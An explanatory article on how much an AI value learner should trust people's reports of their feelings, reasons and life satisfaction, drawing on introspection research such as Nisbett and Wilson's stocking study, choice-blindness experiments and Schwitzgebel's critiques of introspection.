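# How much weight value learning should give first-person reports of experience

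## What value learning is and which kinds of report it uses

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system works out what people value from evidence such as their choices, their ratings and the things they say. The system starts without a fixed goal and acts on its best estimate of those values. Daniel Dewey suggested the approach in 2011, according to *Value learning*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI. The system would consider many possible sets of human values and weigh each by its likelihood. Four years later, Nate Soares set out the open problems in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The concern, according to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that a superintelligent machine would do what its programmers wrote, which might poorly match what they meant.

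Some of the evidence is behaviour. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), a robot learns from the moments when a person steps in to correct it. The software compares the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced, and also compares the robot's actions leading up to the correction. From these pairs it estimates how the person evaluates what the robot does. Other evidence comes from asking people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes a scheme in which researchers ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model on the answers, and optimise an AI system to score well according to that model. Chatbot developers already do something similar with people's rankings of alternative answers.

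People value, among other things, how their lives feel to them. To learn about this, the AI system that infers their values (the learner) relies heavily on first-person reports, in which people describe or rate their own experience. But people misremember what they felt, misstate why they acted, and sometimes say what they think the listener wants to hear.

### Why choices are not enough

A learner might try to avoid all this by watching what people do. Most work on value learning does this with a family of methods called inverse reinforcement learning, which infer what a person wants from their actions, on the assumption that they act effectively to get it. This inference rarely has a unique answer. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want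 tuna and believe the can contains it. Other values never show in action at all. For example, de Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run away from one.

Even a choice that the learner reads correctly can hide the feeling. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome to a person as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where V(o) is the total value of outcome o, r(o) is the value it has in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, by the person's own estimate, to the expected value of some further outcome x. Take Miriam, who gets a flu shot, and some invented numbers. She puts catching flu at −10 and staying well at 0, and she thinks the shot cuts her risk from 40% to 10%. Its impact is then −1 − (−4) = +3. If the shot itself hurts, at −1, the total is +2 and she has it. All that her choice reveals is that the total came out above zero. A system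 that reads choice as reward concludes that Miriam finds vaccination rewarding. (De Font-Reaulx doubts that the basic reward r is simply pleasure or pain, so even a perfect estimate of it would not be a reading of her feelings.)

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad it feels. They illustrate the difference with a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, so his gasp and the jerk of his hand are evidence of a difference that his choices don't reveal. Economists had dropped experienced utility because they argued that nobody can measure a private feeling, and that rational people choose whatever feels best, so their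 choices hold all the information. Kahneman and colleagues reject both arguments.

Even people with intact memory can choose against their own feelings. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges developers to align AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, gives the examples of passive scrolling and late-night videos, which people choose in the moment from systems built to profit from such choices. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, make the same point about chatbots, whose users may prefer flattery to truth. There is slight experimental support. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, paid people who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day to leave it for six weeks. They reported feeling better than a control group that left for one week, by 0.06 of a standard deviation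 on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. A learner that counted only their daily visits could not have detected this difference.

In one direct comparison, however, people's past choices predicted their later choices better than their written instructions did. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between lotteries in 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's past choices, and another received the written instructions. The first predicted 74% of the person's next 13 choices and the second 71%. Two past choices were enough to predict as well as the instructions. The gap seems to come from how people write, since instructions written by an AI worked about as well as the choice data, and a quarter of the participants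 did better with their own instructions.

The result is good evidence about wants that people struggle to put into words, but much less so about feelings. Ellis and Huang scored both agents against later choices. That is the right test for an agent that buys lottery tickets, but the amnesiac's later choices would never have shown that the toaster was bad.

### Five kinds of report

If a value learner needs reports, it has to identify what kind of thing each one is about. Ruth, an invented example, gave up nursing a year ago and has since taken up meditation. One evening she tells an AI assistant five things.

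| Kind of report | What Ruth says | What decides whether she is right |
|---|---|---|
| What I feel now (a momentary report) | "I feel calm." | Her feeling at that moment |
| What I felt before (a retrospective report) | "Last week was miserable." | Her feelings over those seven days |
| How my life is going | "My life is a seven out of ten." | Her own standards, and where she sets the bar |
| Why I feel or chose this | "I left nursing because of the night shifts." | The actual causes of her leaving |
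| What my experience shows about reality | "There is no self." | Whether there are selves |

Official statisticians use a partial version of this scheme. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, divides subjective well-being into life evaluation, affect (feelings and moods) and eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose). Most of the data are life evaluations, and close to 90% of OECD member states collect answers about life satisfaction. *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (Replication Index, 2025) reports that the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, has asked about life satisfaction since 1984 but about feelings only since 2007. It also argues that these measures come from philosophical traditions too far apart to merge into one score. A learner that used all available "well-being data" would be learning mostly from life-satisfaction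 ratings.

Ruth's last statement is unlike the others because it is ambiguous. She may mean that her sense of being someone fell away during meditation, which is an experience she is well placed to describe. If she means that nobody has a self, she is making a claim about everyone, including people who have never meditated, and her calm gives her no special authority on that.

### What a report is evidence of

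Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. What the learner can infer about Ruth's welfare from a report depends on which theory of welfare is correct. Philosophers usually divide these theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Social scientists often use another theory, in which welfare is satisfaction with one's life.

Hedonism is the view that welfare is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. On this view, momentary reports come closest to measuring welfare itself, because they bear on valence, how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. Kahneman and colleagues use such reports to calculate the value of an episode. If every moment counts equally, that value is the sum of the values of its moments, so ten minutes at −2 and five minutes at +4 total zero. A later reply, *Back to Kahneman*, questions how often moments can be summed this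 way. Each report has to capture everything relevant about its moment, and the episode has to be independent of any others it might be combined with. A dinner the night before a funeral probably fails the second condition.

On a desire theory, people are well off to the extent that they get what they want, and their feelings matter only as far as they want them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the difference with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can give its user any experience, such as that of writing a great novel. The user's report of delight is sincere and correct. A hedonist would take it as settling how well off the user is, but a desire theorist would object that the user wanted to write a novel and has not written one. Of Ruth's five statements, a desire theorist would probably care most about her reason for leaving nursing. If she left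 because of the night shifts, a day clinic might suit her, but it would not if she had stopped wanting to look after the sick.

Desires also depend on beliefs. De Font-Reaulx mentions a smoker who wants to smoke only because he thinks it does little harm, and asks whether an AI system should serve that desire or the one he would have if he knew better. Similarly, a person who believes "there is no self" may stop wanting things for her own old age, and a value learner would then have to assess how well founded that belief is.

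On a life satisfaction theory, welfare is a person's favourable judgement of their own life, so a report of "seven out of ten" comes about as close as words can to stating it directly. The working paper *Life satisfaction and its discontents* discusses a case that makes the view attractive, that of a struggling artist who is poor and miserable and would be happier as an accountant, but who firmly judges that painting is the better life for him. A hedonist would have to advise him to retrain. The view's weakness is that a judgement of "good enough" depends on the person's standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis, because he now looks at it with gratitude, but who still believes that he is worse off. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* also argues that the theory is really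 a desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Reports matter least on this view. For example, the learner could find out whether Ruth has friends by asking who visits her.

Laukkonen and colleagues recommend that AI systems not favor any of these theories over the others. That seems right for systems that serve people who disagree. It also means that the learner cannot treat Ruth's statements as one kind of report, because her calm and her rating of seven may move in opposite directions. A designer who averages them has favored some theories over others without noticing.

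### From the event to the inference

Several steps lead from an event in Ruth's life to a conclusion in the learner's model of her, and each can go wrong independently. Suppose the event is a forty-minute meditation on Tuesday with a sore knee, and it produces a mildly unpleasant feeling. Through introspection, the process of forming judgements about one's own current mental states, Ruth judges that she is uncomfortable but fine. By Sunday she has only a memory of the session. When the assistant asks how her meditation went, she settles on the answer "Lovely." The learner infers that Ruth enjoys meditating and schedules more.

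Answering is a separate step because the form of the question partly shapes the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Patients view a treatment more favourably when they hear how many survive it than when they hear how many die, though the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking is an intervention that can shape the preference it was meant to measure. Numerical ratings are also hard to compare, since one person's seven may be another's five. The OECD accepts that people use scales differently but still judges the data meaningful for policy.

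Different kinds of report depend on different parts of the chain, so trust in one does not carry over to another. "I feel calm" does not rely on memory, and it is the best supported of the five kinds. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people's ratings of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks rise with the stimulus in an orderly way, and in much the same way from person to person. Random or careless answers would not produce this pattern. But people gave these ratings while the stimulus was present, so the finding does not show that their reports about last week are reliable.

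It gives even less support to Ruth's reason for leaving nursing, which adds a claim about causes that she may never have observed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compares the factors that participants named as important to their decisions with the factors that statistically drove those decisions. The people whose answers were most stable relied on very few factors but named relatively more. Participants were more accurate when they only had to rank the factors. So even within a single kind of report, a learner may do well to trust how people rank factors more than which factors they list as important. Given an estimate of the errors in each kind of report, the learner can calculate how much to discount it.

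### When a belief alters the report

Ruth believes that meditation calms people, and this belief can affect what she says on Tuesday evening in two ways. It may change her feeling by actually calming her, as a confident doctor's manner can calm a patient. Or it may change only her answer, so that she says "calm" when she is as tense as before, perhaps because that is what meditators say, or because the belief leads her to sincerely misjudge her own state.

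Ruth's report is wrong about the feeling only if her belief changed her answer rather than the feeling itself. Dismissing every report that a belief has influenced would throw out true ones. Kahneman and colleagues note that people learn to like coffee, chili peppers and opera under cultural and social influences that alter the pleasure itself, and we still count the opera lover's enjoyment as real. If Ruth's belief makes her calm, she is still calm, and a hedonist should count it. If she is mistaken, it is in crediting the breathing exercises. The learner needs to separate her report of the calm from her report of its cause, because a friend who tries the same exercises without the belief may get nothing from them.

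Both changes can produce exactly the same words. Allcott and colleagues faced this problem in their Facebook study. They had the control group leave the platform for a week too, so that everyone would feel part of a study about leaving, and they cite earlier work suggesting that people in such experiments seldom distort their answers much. They still could not rule out that knowing about the experiment had influenced the responses. Some of those who stayed away for six weeks may have expected to feel better. If that expectation lifted their mood, the improvement of 0.06 was real. If it changed only their answers, a learner that kept people off Facebook because of those answers would not have made them feel better.

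## Why people misstate the causes of their choices and feelings

When Ruth says that she left nursing because of the night shifts, she is making a claim about cause and effect in her own mind. People make such claims fluently but can be badly wrong. The best-known evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which describes a study presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. Researchers asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice, and virtually all denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked directly.

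In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said things like "My mother uses Tide." People also cited influences that had no effect. More than half of those who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall said that the noise had lowered their ratings of the film, although it had not.

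### Answers from shared theories

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked why they chose or felt something may work out what would plausibly cause it instead of looking inward. They rely on theories about causes that they share with the people around them. Knit and sheerness seem like good reasons to prefer a pair of stockings, but its position on a table doesn't. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may only have asked herself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody she strongly disliked was there.

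If this is right, an outsider with the same theories should explain a person's judgements about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Bellows tested this in an experiment described in the 1977 paper. Women read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. They rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. A separate group never saw the application and guessed how such details would affect them. For ratings of intelligence, both the readers' accounts and the outsiders' guesses closely matched the real effects, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98. For ratings of how much they liked her, the readers' accounts had a correlation of −0.31 with the real effects. Their accounts still agreed closely with the outsiders' guesses,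 with a correlation of 0.89, so the two groups made similar mistakes.

Each of these correlations compares group averages for only five details, so it is weak evidence of how well any one reader knew what had influenced her. Critics who reanalysed the data found signs that the readers did have some access to their reasoning. The standard that Nisbett and Wilson drew from the experiment has lasted better. A correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

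They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have known that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking silly. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study never tested introspection, which would be awareness of the deciding itself, because the interviewers asked what had caused the decision. A shopper might accurately describe how she compared the pairs and settled on one without knowing that position had influenced her. The distinction is fair, but it defends introspection better than it defends the shoppers' answers, which were wrong about the cause. A value learner that asks why someone chose the stockings usually wants to know the cause.

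### Swapped photographs

The stocking study also can't show that any particular person's explanation was false, because some people would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it lay. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individual explanations that had to be false. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

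Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% by any measure, including interviews afterwards. Mostly they went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, for example giving dark hair as the reason when they had in fact picked the blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in their hand was solemn. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. On what they call a radical reading, the similarity casts doubt on ordinary explanations too, since very little in how people talked set the false ones apart. (People did question their own motives more often after a swap, but such remarks came up in only 5% of those explanations.)

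*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way to revive a line of research that was often cited but had no continuing experiments. Researchers have since used the method with much more than faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), shoppers tasted jams and smelled teas. The researchers then secretly switched the containers and had the shoppers explain their preference while sampling their supposed favourite again. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

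How often people notice that their choice has been swapped varies a great deal with the materials. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces but 18% of swaps between sad ones. There does not seem to be a meta-analysis, and a pooled rate might not mean much, because the rate also depends on when researchers ask. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people noticed 19% of the changes at the time, or 61% if later detections are included. Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported about one swap in ten at the time and more than half afterwards.

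That gap suggests that many participants may see the swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. The participants reported 56% of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, the total rose to 92%, with few false alarms. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Ten people never spoke up during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the procedure, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway.

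This is a serious problem for the radical reading, because confabulation means sincerely giving a made-up explanation without knowing it, and a person who knowingly plays along with an odd experiment is only being polite. But playing along probably doesn't account for the whole effect. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original study had ruled out reluctance to speak up. Vogel, in a thesis at Lund University, reports that people still miss false feedback even when researchers tell them in advance to look for it. Grassi and colleagues also used eight swaps per person where the original study used three, which gave people more chances to catch on. Choice blindness looks real but less common than the early figures implied, and a reason someone gives for a swapped choice does not by itself prove confabulation.

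### Asking how instead of why

Nisbett and Wilson wrote in their 1977 paper that their studies could not show that people were never accurate, and that a proper test might involve telling people to watch their own thinking, or coaching them in how to do it. Two later groups ran roughly this kind of test.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students, making three swaps for each. For two of the swaps, they handed over the wrong photograph and asked for reasons, as in the original. For the third, they laid it face down and began a guided interview of 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to return in memory to the moment of choosing, hear the question and see the two faces again, and describe what happened step by step. The interviewer asked how the student had chosen but never why,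 because "why" tends to draw out justifications. The student turned the photograph over only at the end of the interview.

Students detected 80% of the swaps after a guided interview and 33% without one. Counting only immediate detections, the figures were 32% and 10%. The long delay should have made detection harder, so Petitmengin and colleagues attribute the higher detection rate to the repeated recall of the moment of choice. One weakness is that the interviewer knew which photographs were false. The researchers checked the recordings for hints about the faces, but accepted that an interviewer might have shown that they wanted the student to succeed.

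To spot the swap, the students needed to remember which face they had picked, but not why they had picked it. After the interviews they gave much richer accounts of their choices, and one described laying the memory of one face over the other like tracing paper. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the high detection rate supports these accounts, since both came from the same act of recall. It does support them somewhat, but nobody checked the accounts against an independent measure of how the students had decided.

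### When people do know their reasons

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had such a measure. Their participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or between films, with each option described in a table of nine attributes. The researchers then worked out from the choices how much weight each attribute had carried. In the simplest model, a person scores each option as

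V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where x is how good the option is on an attribute and w is how much that attribute counts for the person. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home with the best size and the worst kitchen scores 0.75, and its opposite scores 0.20, so she takes the big one. Over 100 choices, a computer can search for the weights that best reproduce what she did. She then says how much she thinks each attribute counted, and the two sets of weights either match or they don't.

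They matched well. Each participant's correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute and only had to name it, which made the task easier for them. Without the participants who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also asked people about their method, such as whether they had relied on one decisive attribute or had counted the attributes on which each option was better. Between 35% and 47% identified their full method correctly, two to three times the chance rate of one in six. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and only three of them guessed as high as 0.80.

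Two further studies applied Nisbett and Wilson's own standard. Each new participant watched all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. These observers did fairly well, but the people who had made the choices did better. Their correlations were higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were more likely to name the right method. The choosers may have drawn on private knowledge other than introspection, such as memories of house-hunting. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because experience with such choices did not predict accuracy, and observers who were demographically similar to the person they watched did no better than the rest.

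This result is compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues showed participants every attribute in a table and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing. They also shuffled the order of the options and attributes, and their models had no term for position, so a participant could have reported all nine weights perfectly while also favouring whatever was on the right. People seem to know quite well how much the considerations they had in view mattered to them, but the stocking study involved an influence that nobody had thought of as a consideration. Decisions to leave a job or a marriage involve both kinds of influence, and people explain them months later instead of minutes later.

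Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues suggest that some people may have been inaccurate because they weren't paying attention to how they were deciding, even though the process was open to introspection. They propose testing this by guiding people's attention inward while they choose and seeing whether accuracy improves. If they are right, a poor explanation can reflect how someone was paying attention that day, and asking at a better time might get a better answer.

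A learner can't use people's confidence to judge whose explanations to trust. In Morris and colleagues' studies, people's ratings of their own insight did not predict their accuracy. The psychologist Emily Pronin coined the term "introspection illusion" for the related tendency to treat one's own introspection as a direct view of where one's thoughts and feelings come from, while regarding other people's as unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson trace the feeling of direct access partly to a confusion between the contents of the mind and its workings. When they asked an acquaintance how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name, he said he knew exactly how he had done it. He had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but his answer didn't explain how he had remembered that surname.

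### What a learner can do with a stated reason

For a value learner, a stated reason is a hypothesis about a cause, and some hypotheses deserve more trust than others. Ruth's night shifts were hard to overlook and are a plausible reason to quit, and Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to be right more often in such cases. But many former nurses would guess the same reason for her, so her report may add little to what the learner could have guessed. The learner could check by asking other nurses to predict what would bring someone like Ruth back, and seeing whether her own explanation leads to a better prediction.

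The way an assistant asks also matters. If it wants to know why someone liked a flat, it should ask soon after the viewing and before showing them the listing again. It should ask what they noticed and how they compared the flat with the others, and it can also ask how much each feature counted. Asking doesn't help with influences that people don't think of as reasons, such as the order in which the assistant lists the flats. To detect that influence, it has to vary the order and observe whether people's choices change.

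An assistant learning a user's values should probably ask how much they like something before asking why. In one of Wilson's later experiments, people's ratings of some puzzles predicted how long they would play with them less well if they had first written down their reasons for liking or disliking them. The assistant also needs an accurate record of what the user chose. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that when an option is secretly swapped for the one people chose, their liking for it can rise within seconds of the choice. If an assistant confidently misremembers a user's choice, the user could sincerely defend the wrong option and perhaps begin to prefer it.

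None of this is a reason to doubt Ruth's misery when she says that the night shifts made her miserable, but the learner should treat the cause as a separate claim. Nisbett and Wilson made the same distinction. They accepted that people know their current sensations and know their own emotions at least better than an observer does, though they also reviewed experiments in which behaviour changed and reported feelings did not. Whether people misjudge the feelings themselves is a separate question that needs its own evidence. Nisbett and Wilson describe interviews with insomniacs who blamed stress or anxiety for their sleeplessness and overlooked causes such as an overheated bedroom. A learner that accepted such an explanation might recommend therapy to someone whose bedroom was too hot, but it would still be right to conclude that the person was lying awake and wanted to sleep.

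## Whether people can be wrong about what they feel now

Ruth can be wrong about why she feels calm, but it is harder to see how she could be wrong about feeling calm if she is sincere and knows what the word means. Some psychologists who study happiness treat such reports as true by definition. Skidelsky (2014), in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?*, quotes a textbook by Michael Argyle: "If people say they are happy then they are happy." If that were right, a value learner could give full weight to any sincere report of a present feeling.

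The blogger Scott Alexander defended the claim that people can't be wrong about what they feel now in *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), after an argument with readers about the states of deep absorption that some meditators report. He argues that people who seem to be wrong about an experience are wrong about something else. If a man says he isn't hungry and then wolfs down a meal, Alexander says, his body needed food but he had no conscious feeling of hunger, so his report was accurate. Someone who denies being angry with his father but storms off at any mention of him has, in Alexander's view, an unresolved trauma that affects his behaviour without being a conscious feeling of anger. People who say that a drug slows time may think no faster than usual, but time does feel slow to them.

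Nautilus' *You Can Have Emotions You Don't Feel* describes an experiment by Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge that gives this some support. They showed people happy or sad faces too briefly for anyone to see, then offered them a new lemon-lime drink. Those shown happy faces drank more of it and rated it higher, but nobody reported a change of mood. On Alexander's view, these people were right about their mood, and the faces influenced them without making them feel anything.

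### The woman without thoughts

Alexander came to doubt the claim because of a story from the writer Sam Harris. A woman told a Tibetan Buddhist teacher that her mind was completely still and that she had not had a thought for over a week. The teacher suggested that everyone wait and asked her to say when she noticed the next one. She soon looked doubtful, and within about half a minute it was clear that she had been thinking all along, mostly about how free of thought she was. She seems to have honestly overlooked her own thoughts, since a liar could have kept up the pretence.

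Alexander tries to defend his claim by supposing that the thoughts were unconscious until she looked for them. But they would have to be fairly complex, and she would have to be able to spot them as soon as she paid attention. He compares her to someone who sees a woman under a tree in a trick drawing but misses the bearded man formed by the same lines.

The story is only an anecdote, and the request to watch for a thought may have caused one. She also relied on memory for most of that week. But she claimed in the present tense that her mind was still, and she withdrew the claim herself.

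Alexander worries that his defence is "kind of tautological", since he can answer any example by separating the experience from something else. A distinction in Schwitzgebel's *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007) helps to test this. People can use "appears" to give an opinion, as in "it appears to me that the Democrats are headed for defeat", or to describe how something looks, as when they say that one line in an optical illusion appears longer, though they may know it isn't.

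If Ruth's "I feel calm" only gives her opinion of her own state, her sincerity guarantees that she holds that opinion, but not that she is calm, which is what the learner is meant to find out. If she is describing the calm itself, the calm is separate from her opinion of it, and nothing guarantees that the two match. Schwitzgebel remarks that infallibility is easy to achieve. For example, "I'm speaking" is true whenever anyone says it aloud, even if the speaker has no skill at self-observation.

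So Alexander's defence is empty as a general rule, because no evidence could count against it. But his account of a particular case can still be right. For example, the claim that the man at the dinner table felt no hunger is substantive and might be false.

### Feelings that go unnoticed

Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein, in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating*, describe a common experience that makes the woman's mistake easier to understand. People reading a book often realise that they have been daydreaming for some time and have taken in nothing. They were conscious of the daydream throughout but had not noticed that they were daydreaming, or they would have stopped either the daydream or the reading. Schooler and colleagues think that people likewise always feel something but only sometimes notice what it is. All three say that a spouse has had to tell them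 they were unhappy.

A person who hasn't noticed a feeling makes an error about it if someone asks whether she has it and she sincerely answers "no". In *Affective Ignorance*, Jäger (2009) shows how failing to notice a feeling and being wrong about it are connected. He defines self-intimation as the claim that anyone in an emotional state believes that she is in it, and anyone not in it believes that she is not. Infallibility is the claim that whatever she believes about being in the state is true. For people who don't hold contradictory beliefs, self-intimation implies infallibility. Suppose Ruth believes that she isn't angry. If she were angry, self-intimation would make her believe that too, and she would contradict herself. So she can't be angry. A single consistent person who is sincerely wrong about being angry is therefore a counterexample to both claims. Self-intimation also implies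 that nobody is ever unsure, yet people often seem unsure when asked whether they are happy or anxious.

Jäger draws on several experiments to show that such errors happen. In one, people worked for three hours in a simulated office, some of them exposed to low-level noise. The noise raised bodily and behavioural signs of stress, but the two groups gave similar ratings of how bothered or tense they felt. Other experiments looked at "repressors", people who report little anxiety but describe their own conduct in unrealistically flattering terms. When they watched footage of industrial accidents, for instance, they reacted at least as strongly as other people in heart rate, facial expression and other ways, but reported little or no distress.

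Alexander could say that these people were physically stressed but felt calm. Jäger answers that openly anxious people reacted in much the same way and called their state anxiety, so anyone who denies that the repressors were anxious has to explain the difference. That is a fair challenge, but the result with the lemon-lime drink suggests a possible reply, because an emotional influence apparently worked there without any feeling. The office workers may also have got used to the noise, so that it no longer felt bad. The experiments show that "I'm not stressed" is poor evidence about the body, but they don't settle whether it was also wrong about the feeling.

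*Unknown pleasures* (Bramble, 2019) quotes an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron in which the feeling itself seems to go unnoticed. A refrigerator whines for so long that you stop hearing it. When the compressor cuts out, you notice a glorious silence and a headache, and you realise that the noise had been spoiling your experience for some time. The philosopher Fred Feldman replies, much as Alexander would, that the sound was in your ears but not in your conscious experience until it began to change, so there was no unpleasant feeling to miss. Bramble objects that you notice relief, which normally follows something unpleasant.

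Bramble's reading seems more natural to me than Feldman's only if the headache is left out,

 because a noise that you don't consciously hear could still give you a headache, and quiet would then come as a relief. A learner doesn't have to settle the matter. It can arrange a day without the noise and ask again. If people feel better, the quiet is better for them, whatever the whine had felt like. But it should give little weight to "nothing is bothering me" as evidence about a steady background condition.

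### Errors made with care

Schwitzgebel argues that people can be badly wrong about their current experience even when they attend to it carefully. Most people he asks say that a wide area of their desk looks sharp at any one moment. But the eye picks out fine detail only in a central region about as wide as a thumbnail at arm's length. If someone stares straight ahead and slowly brings in a playing card from the side, they can't tell a jack from a queen until the card is almost at the centre of their view.

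Schwitzgebel accepts that the card test measures what people can see, not what their experience is like. So he also asks them to attend to parts of the scene they aren't looking directly at. Most then decide that their experience was never as sharp as they had said. He suspects that they had looked directly at each object to check it, and so found each one clear. Even if their first answer was right, careful introspection led them to a wrong answer the second time.

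Experts are no better at judging their own experience. In 2002, philosophers of mind at a summer seminar spent a week on whether thinking has an experiential character of its own, beyond any images and feelings that come with it. At the end, 17 said that it did and eight disagreed. Schwitzgebel finds it hard to believe that the split reflects real differences in experience, because the participants were so alike in body and behaviour.

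These are errors about the structure of experience, but value learning usually depends on whether Ruth is enjoying herself, and seldom on how wide her field of clear vision is. In Schwitzgebel's closest example, his wife says that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He checks sincerely and finds no anger, but he says he is usually wrong, because she reads his face better than he introspects. This is one man's account, and it assumes that the anger in his face was also a feeling. He also concedes that his self-image interferes with his judgment, but points out that this will nearly always happen when people judge their own emotions.

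Schwitzgebel grants that vivid pains are hard to get wrong, but he objects that optimists generalise from them, even though people confuse mild pains with itches and tingles. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, warn pessimists not to confuse being aware of an experience with being aware that one is having it. One kind of introspection may survive the pessimists' doubts because of this distinction. But a learner receives only what people say, and Schwitzgebel has to recognise that he is angry in order to say "I'm angry".

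### Happiness as more than a feeling

Skidelsky accepts that nobody can doubt being in pain, but he thinks happiness is different, because calling someone happy usually means describing a disposition, a tendency to feel and act in certain ways. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Olga grieves sincerely for her dead fiancé but soon recovers. Skidelsky imagines a sister who grieves as much in the first week but goes on grieving for years. In that first week their feelings are the same, yet only the sister is deeply unhappy, and Olga could easily be wrong about whether she is too. In *Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, Haybron (2022) likewise says that on his theory happiness consists largely in dispositions, such as a tendency towards a cheerful mood.

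Skidelsky argues that happiness is also about something, and so it depends on beliefs. A man on a positive-thinking course repeats that his life is getting better until he says it spontaneously and rates his happiness at eight out of ten. In sober moments he admits that his life isn't improving. Skidelsky thinks it plausible that the man is not really happy. Happiness also shows in what people do, so others can have good grounds to doubt what a person says about it.

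A hedonist could reject much of this and say that the man on the course feels good for as long as it lasts. But "I'm happy" can be a much larger claim than "I feel cheerful right now". This matters to a learner because the larger claim can be right about this evening and still be wrong about next month.

Skidelsky thinks people are probably reliable judges of their own happiness generally. But he argues that researchers can call them reliable only if they already have another measure to compare the answers with, such as how often people smile or whether their circumstances are good. He compares surveys to early thermometers, which had to agree broadly with how hot things felt to the hand before anyone could trust them to correct that feeling. Surveys can add detail, for example that unemployment lowers reported happiness by 20% more than divorce does, but people would have no reason to believe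 them if they regularly contradicted everything else people know about happiness.

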